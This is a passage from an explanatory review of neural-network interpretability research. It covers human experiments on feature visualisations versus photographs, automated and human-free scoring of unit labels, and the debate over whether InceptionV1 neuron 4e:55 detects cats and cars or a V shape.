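The study doesn't support the claim that visualisations are better than photographs at separating causes from what accompanies them. It may not be strong evidence against the claim either, because there is some reason to doubt that the task was sensitive enough. The blurred photographs came close to pointing out the area that mattered, yet they helped no more than the others did. If such a strong hint made no difference, the task may also miss a real difference between visualisations and photographs.

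How the researchers placed the squares may be part of the problem. The area that matters least is probably empty background, so participants would often compare an object with the sky and only rarely a bird with the branch it sits on. The square also covers about a sixth of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, enough to hide a dog's eye and much of its face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. A more precise test would use photographs that contain both the suspected cause and the thing that usually appears with it, and cover each in turn.

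The photographs' ten-point lead from the first task disappeared, as one would expect if part of it had come from matching cows with cows. But all the scores were between 60% and 70%, which left little room for a difference in either direction.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and later networks might have units that are easier to understand, for example because a larger network has more room to give each feature its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine networks on the same two-photograph task. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. The experiment covered 767 units, and 76,000 answers from people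 recruited online passed the quality checks.

With photographs as reference images, participants scored around 80% for every network, and they did no better on the newer and larger networks than on GoogLeNet. They scored lower with visualisations than with photographs on all seven convolutional networks tested with both.

One of the seven networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its visualisations helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that such networks produce less speckle, but photographs still helped much more.

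The comparison could have been unfair to visualisations, because their developers had tuned the method for GoogLeNet. To reduce this risk, the researchers chose the number of search steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. They also required the visualisations to activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph did. They did not retune every part of the method, so some of the disadvantage may remain.

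When participants saw photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their unconfident ones for almost all the networks. With visualisations, this held for two networks at most, so participants usually couldn't tell when the images had misled them.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by using less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, though these still activated the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations. The researchers did not test visualisations at the harder 95th and 85th percentiles.

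The earlier unit that responds to fur or wheels, $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$, shows how this can happen. Someone who has seen its visualisation, which contains only fur, will correctly choose a furry picture over an empty one. But the visualisation won't help them choose between a picture of a wheel (activation 2) and an empty picture (activation 0), because neither contains fur.

A participant who had also seen the minimum image, which is empty, could still get the answer right by elimination. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said they had reasoned this way. Their correct answers would not show that they understood what the unit responds to.

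The harder test would be unfair if the strongest activations came from a separate kind of behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that the activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, which they take as a sign that the reference and test photographs elicit the same kind of behaviour. That doesn't quite follow, because the activations of $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$ could also taper off smoothly even though some come from fur and others from wheels. But if many real units are like this, the visualisations describe those units poorly, and the harder test is fair because it reveals this.

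### Transformers and newer methods

Two of the nine networks were vision transformers. The researchers tested these with only photographs, because the usual search did not produce coherent images for them. Another group had published a method that did, but its images were unintelligible without a step that added large-scale noise. Zimmermann and colleagues thought the method amounted to a random search for activating images, so they did not use it.

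The experiments therefore don't show whether visualisations help people understand units in a vision transformer. They also don't cover the newer ways of making the images, such as MACO, VITAL and the methods based on diffusion models, because all three studies with visualisations used the 2017 method or an adaptation of it. More natural-looking images might well be easier to match with photographs. But an image that borrows more from photographs may also include things that often appear with the cause, such as a cow when the unit responds to grass, so a better score in the two-photograph task would not show whether people had understood the cause.

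### A program in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with human participants would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a calculation.

Their program uses DreamSim, an existing measure of how similar two pictures look, which its developers had adjusted to agree with human judgements. Write $E^+$ for the strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ for the weakly activating ones, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and the images in a set $E$. The program calculates how much better the photograph fits the first set than the second:

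$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the test photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)\right]}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how steeply confidence rises with the difference in similarity, and the researchers set it using human results for 5% of the units. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

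Suppose that $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the weakly activating ones, and that the figures for $q^-$ are 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta(q^+) = 0.2$ and $\Delta(q^-) = -0.1$. The difference is 0.3, and with $\alpha = 6$ the probability is about 0.86. If each photograph were equally similar to both sets, the probability would be 0.5.

The score correlates well with human performance, at 0.80 across the units from the 2023 study. The researchers estimate that random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. They also used the program to pick the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks from those nobody had yet tested. When 236 people then did the task, they found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen units and the low-scoring ones harder, as predicted.

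Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable by this measure, and networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The researchers used natural examples as reference images because people had done better with them. They report that the score can also be applied to feature visualisations, but the large comparison does not measure how well visualisations work.

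### Prediction by matching pictures

The program only compares pictures and has no access to the network that contains the unit, yet it predicts human scores almost as well as the noise in those scores allows. People could therefore be choosing the photograph that looks most like the reference images, without forming any idea of what the unit responds to. Participants in the 2023 study were instructed to judge which set of reference images a photograph fitted better, which encouraged this kind of matching.

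Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed a ResNet-50 through its training and found that its average score was already above chance before training began. Its units seemed to respond largely to colour at that stage, so matching colours was often enough to predict correctly. Correct predictions are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a concept.

Matching works especially well when the two test photographs come from opposite extremes. Someone who thinks unit 143 detects dogs' heads and someone who thinks it detects fur will both choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car. Their answers would differ for a furry object without a head, or for the spoon that activates the unit, but randomly chosen extreme pairs would rarely include such a case. A high score therefore shows that the reference images give people a roughly correct idea of what activates the unit, but it is much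 weaker evidence for one description over another.

Recognising objects probably also helps. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, the channels that everyone got right seemed to correspond to clear shapes or parts of objects, such as those that separate dogs from humans. The researchers did not always know how participants had succeeded on other channels, and wrote that "we are also often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

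Most participants in the later studies were lay people, and there is only weak evidence that they miss things a specialist would see. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and those familiar with neural networks, though the groups were small. The two researchers who took the occlusion test did only slightly better than everyone else.

A more serious limitation is that the specialists, like the lay people, had only a fixed set of images and a choice between two answers. A researcher studying a unit can make more images, edit them, and look for photographs that would refute a guess. The experiments measure what people can learn from the images at a glance, which is how readers of a paper usually see them, but not how much the images help in a longer investigation.

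Natural examples, when available, are better than visualisations for making quick predictions about photographs. Visualisations are better than no images in the easiest version of the task and when part of a photograph is covered, but they help very little when the test photographs are slightly less extreme. A researcher could test whether people understood the unit by choosing photographs for which rival descriptions of it lead to different predictions. Someone would have to put those descriptions into words, whereas participants in these experiments could choose a photograph without doing so.

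## Can a unit's meaning be put into words, and how is the wording tested?

A researcher who gets a feature visualisation full of wet noses and muzzles will probably label the unit "dog snout". A label is a description in words of what the unit responds to. This one goes beyond the picture by implying that photographs of snouts activate the unit, even ones that look nothing like the picture, and that photographs without snouts do not.

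Units that respond differently can share the same picture, so a researcher who is sure what the picture shows may still mislabel the unit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a medical example. A neuron in a program that reads chest X-rays might seem to represent lung opacity when it actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A radiologist could correctly identify the opacity in every X-ray shown and still give the neuron the wrong label.

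### Two ways for a label to be wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat a label as a claim that the unit is active on an input if and only if the input fits the label. The claim is wrong if some inputs fit the label but leave the unit inactive, or if some inputs activate the unit but don't fit the label. Looking at the images that most activate a unit can reveal only the second kind of error.

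Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, 90 of those 100 show dogs, and the whole set contains 500 dog images.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unit inactive | 410 | 9,490 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Someone who inspects the activating images finds a dog in nine out of ten, so "dog" looks 90% right. But the unit does not respond to 410 of the 500 dogs. A fairer score divides the number of images that fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of these. This is the intersection over union, or IoU:

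$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{90}{100 + 500 - 90} = \frac{90}{510} \approx 0.18.$$

The unit might respond only to snouts in close-up. If 110 images show a dog snout in close-up and 88 of them activate the unit, the label "dog snout in close-up" has an IoU of $88/122$, or about 0.72. This label fits 88% of the activating images, while "dog" fits 90%, so a researcher who used that share alone would choose the worse label.

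Plain accuracy is no better a guide. "Dog" correctly predicts whether the unit is active for 95.8% of the 10,000 images, but a label that fits none of the images would be right for 99%, because the unit is nearly always inactive.

### Choosing a label from a list

*Network Dissection* (2017) made IoU a standard way of labelling units in image networks. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with pixel-by-pixel annotations for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method has four steps:

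1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every Broden image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Mark the positions above the threshold, and stretch the result to the size of the picture.
4. For every concept in Broden, calculate the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels annotated with that concept, over the whole collection.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a version in which a unit counts as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Even a good match gives a low IoU because the marked area is small by design. If a concept covers 5% of all the pixels, the marked 0.5% can't give an IoU above 0.1 even when every marked pixel falls inside the concept. But "detector" is a strong word for a unit that passes such a low threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations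 via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that changing the threshold affects how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank against one another. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make any particular label more accurate.

The list of concepts is a more basic limitation. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit that matches an ordinary concept gets a low score if Broden has no annotations for that concept.

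*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) does not need the annotations. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. For each image $i$ and phrase $j$, the method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score $P_{ij}$ for how well the phrase suits the image. It then records the unit's average activation for each image and labels the unit with the phrase whose scores across the images most resemble those activations. Researchers can use any list of phrases, but the method depends on CLIP's associations between phrases and images. It also gives every unit the best-matching phrase on the list, even if the match is poor.

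### Labels written by a language model

A list of phrases is less useful for units that respond to text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the labels instead. They applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model:

1. GPT-4 receives text excerpts together with the neuron's activations, and writes a short label.
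2. GPT-4 receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation for each word or piece of a word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

This simulation score is a version of forward simulation in which a language model replaces the person. OpenAI's post of the same title reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

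Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the best labels, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fitted the label.

Only 64% of the examples that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its label. Labels randomly paired with neurons scored zero on a measure that combines the two figures, so the real labels did contain information. But the neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence and not to "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 labels, higher simulation scores did not go with better audit results (the correlation was −0.1).

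The choice of test excerpts explains much of this. Bills and colleagues calculated each score on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this happens about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score.

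The dog example has the same weakness, because five images drawn at random from the set of 10,000 have an 81% chance of including none of the 410 dogs that leave the unit inactive.

These figures describe the language models of 2023. Scores rose with the capability of the model that wrote the labels, so current models would probably write better labels. But a more capable model would not solve the sampling problem, because most of the samples would still lack the evidence against a label that is too broad.

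### Testing the scores

By 2025 researchers were scoring labels in so many different ways that their results were hard to compare. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that 19 earlier studies could all be described as using a formula to compare two lists of numbers, one for how strongly the unit responded to each input and one for how well the label fitted each input. They then tested 18 such formulas.

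Their two sanity checks start from a correct label. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs that fit, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of inputs that fit by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. For a unit that is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and a label that originally fits exactly those images, the results are as follows:

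| Score | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating images that fit (recall) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of fitting images that activate (precision) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the 90% in the dog example. Broadening the label doesn't lower it, so "animal" scores at least as well as "dog". This matters because, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, the most common way to evaluate a label is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits them, which measures recall. Two of these three researchers had used a close variant to evaluate *CLIP-Dissect*.

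Precision has the opposite fault. Accuracy falls a little in both tests here, but hardly at all for units that are active less often.

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, IoU, the F1 score, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had done. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups, also failed. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-photograph task from the human prediction experiments as closely related to this measure.

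Most of the failures came from units that were rarely active. When a unit was active on more than 10% of the inputs, every score except recall passed the extra labels test, but many units are active far less often than that.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose correct label was known, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs 0.66. They say that a reliable score must pass the two tests, but that a score can pass both and still be unreliable. For example, neither test detects when a label has a high IoU on one collection of images and a low one on another.

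### Does the label survive a change of data?

Yan and colleagues worked out how far a score on a sample can differ from the score on the whole population of inputs it came from. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, finding a concept to match a given unit instead of training a network to match a given concept. The standard theory of how well results carry over from a sample therefore applies to both.

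Suppose there are $|C|$ candidate labels and $n$ images, drawn independently. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of every candidate is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.023. The formula for IoU is the same except that $n$ counts only the images that fit the label or activate the unit. For "dog" that is 510 images, and $r$ rises to about 0.10. The true IoU could therefore be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.28, even though 10,000 images sounds like plenty. For rare concepts the margin is wider still. Accuracy has the smallest margin, but a precise estimate of accuracy is of little use when a label that fits nothing can score 99%.

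The same result guarantees that the chosen label is within $2r$ of the best candidate on the list. Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but even the best candidate may be a poor description of the unit.

They also measure stability by drawing 100 new samples from the original images, with repetition, and labelling the unit again for each sample. They then report the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. In their test on a ResNet-50, *Network Dissection* gave more stable and more concrete labels than *CLIP-Dissect*, which produced some as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They can guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, but only if that label is on the original list and beats every other candidate by a clear margin.

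All 100 samples come from the same collection. If lung opacity and a hospital's markings always occur together in it, the label "lung opacity" will be stable across the samples even if the unit responds to the markings instead.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the collection of text used to study it. They looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking documents or other objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a convincing label, and a researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to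 doubt that label.

Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining patterns. Across four collections of sentences, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

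Random directions in the layer's activity did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of the sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT producing similar activity for sentences with similar meanings, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together in that activity and share a topic. The topic changes from one collection to the next because the four collections occupy different regions of the activity. A consistent theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network has devoted a unit to that theme.

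Some units may be exceptions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word and argues that they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. The paper also uses a deliberately varied collection of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if all of a neuron's top examples came from one part of it.

Each label for neuron 221 may be roughly right for its own collection, but it is a mistake to say that the neuron detects song titles without naming the collection. The same applies to labels for image units, since "dog" may be accurate for holiday photographs but not for a collection that includes foxes and shaggy carpets.

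### Making new images from the label

Generating the test images is one way to avoid the limits of an existing collection. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn a proposed label into a prompt for an image generator and check whether the resulting pictures activate the unit.

The method first keeps only units with a clear preference, meaning those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least several times their median. For each unit, it takes the 20 images that activate the unit most, crops them to the most active region, and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks the two best phrases for each group from a fixed list, so a unit can have several labels. The generator draws pictures for each phrase. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images do.

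The phrases for neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Both came from images that strongly activate the neuron. Although "small round beards" had looked plausible, its activation rate on new pictures was 0.26, compared with 0.98 for "curly dense coat".

For a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, against 58% for *CLIP-Dissect*. Much of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard labels with below-average rates before averaging the rest. Without this verification step, their figure was 73%. The method therefore seems to propose better labels as well as remove bad ones, although leaving out units without a clear preference probably helps too. On a network trained on satellite images, which look quite unlike the generator's pictures, the rate fell to 75%.

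The activation rate is a form of precision, so it can't show that a label is too narrow. "Dog" would score low for the unit that responds to close-up snouts, as it should. But "poodle snout in close-up" might score 100% even though it leaves out every other breed. Oikarinen and colleagues make this criticism of tests based on generated inputs in general. Also, a picture of a curly coat will usually include the rest of the dog, and the test doesn't show which of them activates the neuron.

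### Good labels for an untrained network

Much recent labelling concerns units that researchers construct. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to separate the mixture. This is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes a list $x$ of activations from one layer of the network under study and tries to reproduce it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d .$$

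The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, but TopK sets all except its $k$ largest entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. With 1,000 neurons, an expansion of 64 times and $k = 32$, $z$ has 64,000 entries, of which at most 32 are nonzero for each piece of text. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, responds to one thing that people can name. There are too many latents to label by hand, so language models usually write and score the labels.

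In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested automated labels on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the random and the original networks, then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a label, they gave a language model text with certain words highlighted and asked it to judge whether those words activated the latent.

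Random and trained networks scored similarly, especially among the larger models. A control that represented each word with fresh noise at every occurrence scored close to chance, so the test does not give everything a high score. Among the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier research on one-layer models also found a clear difference.

The labels for the random networks can still be accurate. Random weights produce similar activity each time the same word occurs, and an autoencoder can isolate that activity. "Responds to the word *Tuesday*" could therefore correctly describe a latent in a network that can't use the word for anything. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few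 words, but in the trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to something more abstract than individual words.

The result undermines an inference researchers often want to make, that a high average score means they have found what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues raised the same problem for saliency maps by randomising a network's weights. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend reporting a randomised network's score alongside the trained network's, which would be just as easy to do for labels of units in InceptionV1.

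### Must the concept already have a name?

All these tests use existing words. If a unit responds consistently to something that no short phrase describes, every candidate label will score badly, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the unit responds to nothing in particular. OpenAI's post on GPT-2 mentions this possibility and adds that some neurons may represent concepts people don't understand.

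Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They therefore expect human words to fit machine concepts inexactly in general, even where the two appear to match, and propose inventing new words for machine concepts. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked the positive or negative tone of a text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, to remind readers that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet understood.

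Their best evidence comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Some machine concepts are therefore new to people but learnable. This does not show that such concepts are common in image classifiers, which learn from categories people chose.

One objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have such a description, but reply that using it would be as awkward as describing a house every time you wanted to mention one. This disagreement is partly about convenience, but it becomes more substantial if some units have no description short enough for anyone to use. Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues answer that machines that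 surpass people will probably move further from human concepts.

Huang and colleagues have a different complaint, that ordinary language is vague. For example, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, and they remark that explanations "often need their own explanations". A new word could be more exact, but only if someone defined it precisely.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to give a new word a fixed meaning through training. They added "good$_M$" to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model, and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word until asking for a "good$_M$" answer produced answers that Gemma itself rated highly. When asked for "extremely good$_M$" answers, Gemma produced answers with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$" ones. The latter tended to be refusals, which suggests that Gemma rates refusals lower.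 The difference in ratings is small, and the word describes the behaviour of the whole model, not of a unit.

New words can also make labelling too easy. If "furrish" means whatever activates unit 143, then it has an IoU of 1 but explains nothing, much like the trivial interpretation that Sun and Toneva describe. Hewitt and colleagues guard against this by requiring a new word to be reusable, informative and possible for the learner to grasp. For a unit, that suggests teaching people the word with one set of images, then checking whether they can apply it correctly to new images without running the network. Feature visualisations could help teach a concept that no phrase covers, although photographs have worked better in the prediction experiments so far.

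The dispute matters most for units that respond to several apparently unrelated things. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the label "cat or car" may get a high IoU, but the score can't show whether the unit combines two concepts or responds to one that nobody has named.

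## When one unit responds to cats and cars, which interpretation is right?

The unit behind the "cat or car" example is channel 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, usually called neuron 4e:55. Its feature visualisations show cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a polysemantic neuron, and it became the most famous one in the field. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in an essay that he and his co-authors had misread the images, and that the neuron responds to a V shape.

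*Zoom In* proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth serious study, and described InceptionV1 as surprisingly understandable at this scale. It judged it too optimistic to expect every neuron to yield an understandable concept if investigated closely enough, because networks often contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

A neuron's activations can show that it responds to both cats and cars, but whether cats and cars are unrelated depends on which links people have thought of. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These inputs look less alike than a cat's face and a fox's, yet the neuron seems to have one meaning because everyone knows the connection. A single meaning looks much less likely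 for a language-model neuron in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which is active on six short sequences of text with no apparent connection. The same paper also shows a neuron that responds only to French.

### How unrelated things could share a neuron

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. Suppose that a network has two neurons but needs to keep track of three things, and that the neurons can take negative values. It could represent each thing as a direction:

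| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 |

If $h$ is the activity of the two neurons and $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, a later layer can read the feature off as

$$\max(0,\; w_i \cdot h).$$

For a picture of a cat, $h = (0.5,\, 0.87)$. The reading for "cat" is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the formula turns into 0, so all three are correct. For a picture with both a cat and a car, $h = (1, 0)$, and the readings for "cat" and "car" are only 0.5 each. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of the three features contain more than one. The network can therefore represent an extra feature with only occasional errors.

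Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars, but the pairing is arbitrary in this network. The network would work just as well if the directions for "car" and "flower" were swapped, and the neuron would then respond to cats and flowers. If real networks are like this, studying one neuron at a time is a poor way to understand them. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders for this reason.

However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a unit can become polysemantic. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. If a network has two neurons and only two features, with "cat" at $(0.71,\, 0.71)$ and "car" at $(0.71,\, {-0.71})$, neuron 1 again responds to both, but the network has enough neurons and the features never interfere. The other two ways are features that the network represents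 non-linearly, and representations built from parts without distinct features. So even if cats and cars have nothing in common, the images of 4e:55 can't show why they share a neuron.

### The V shape

Cammarata calls his essay of 15 October informal and a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Such a company benefits if people believe that networks can be understood. But the essay also revises Cammarata's own best-known work, which few people do lightly.

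He had looked at the images of 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might all show. The pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. IBTimes UK adds that V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes activate the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train as other triggers, and reports that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

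The pool table and the bullet train are good evidence against "cat or car" as a complete label, since they are neither. The snail's shell is less informative, because the neuron should stay inactive for it under both labels. The dobermann is a problem for a loose version of the new label, such as Hindustan Times's description of the neuron as identifying pointy objects, because a dobermann's long muzzle is arguably as pointed as a cat's face. Cat legs also need explaining. Two legs might form a V where they meet, but a label loose enough to include them would probably include the legs of most animals and some tables.

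Cammarata says the neuron is one of more than a hundred in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. But "V shape" and "pose" are different labels. A flat V drawn on paper has the right outline but isn't an object turned at an angle, so a neuron that detects poses might not respond to it.

Head Topics reports that the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This could mean only that pictures of cats and cars activate the neuron because they contain Vs. It could also mean that a cat's fur or a car's headlights raise the activation beyond what the outline contributes, in which case "V shape" is also an incomplete interpretation.

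Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he found the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the network. That may show how easily researchers overlook a simple description once they have a label. But a description drawn from a set of images is still a guess about those images. Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text, and other photographs might likewise suggest a different description of 4e:55.

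### Growing into new meanings

The essay's general explanation for apparently mixed neurons is what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects, and may then extend to things related to those. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a little-noticed subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons.

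IBTimes UK presents the V shape as an instance of recursive generalization, but the two explanations differ. If 4e:55 responds to V shapes, everything that activates it shares a visible property, which recursive generalization doesn't require. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy", and a similar chain could lead from cats' faces to the fronts of cars. The right description would then be a list of related meanings and how each led to the next.

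It is easy to think of a chain between almost any two things, so the explanation needs evidence beyond its plausibility. The best evidence comes from watching a neuron during training. If recursive generalization is right, the intermediate responses should appear before the distant ones, as when "diy" comes before "do it yourself". If superposition is right, a response to cars could appear in a cat neuron with nothing in between. Cammarata says that the growth pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A retrained copy of InceptionV1 would have different neurons, so testing 4e:55 this way would require versions of the original network saved during training.

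Another of Cammarata's examples is convincing for a different reason. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, and he thought he had found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. The decoding could easily have produced something else, so it tested the label.

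The essay also revisits the evidence that introduced superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread out over several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, as the later layer does in the two-neuron example. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it, that he never saw another such circuit, and that to his knowledge nobody has published one. If he is right, the original example from this network was not superposition. Superposition may still happen, but one would need to check many more circuits to say how common it is.

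Cammarata's strongest argument about vision networks comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easily interpretable. He trained a version with the same number of parameters and the same training data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He judges 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easily interpretable. If the original neurons were mixed because the network had too few of them, a network of the same size should have had the same problem.

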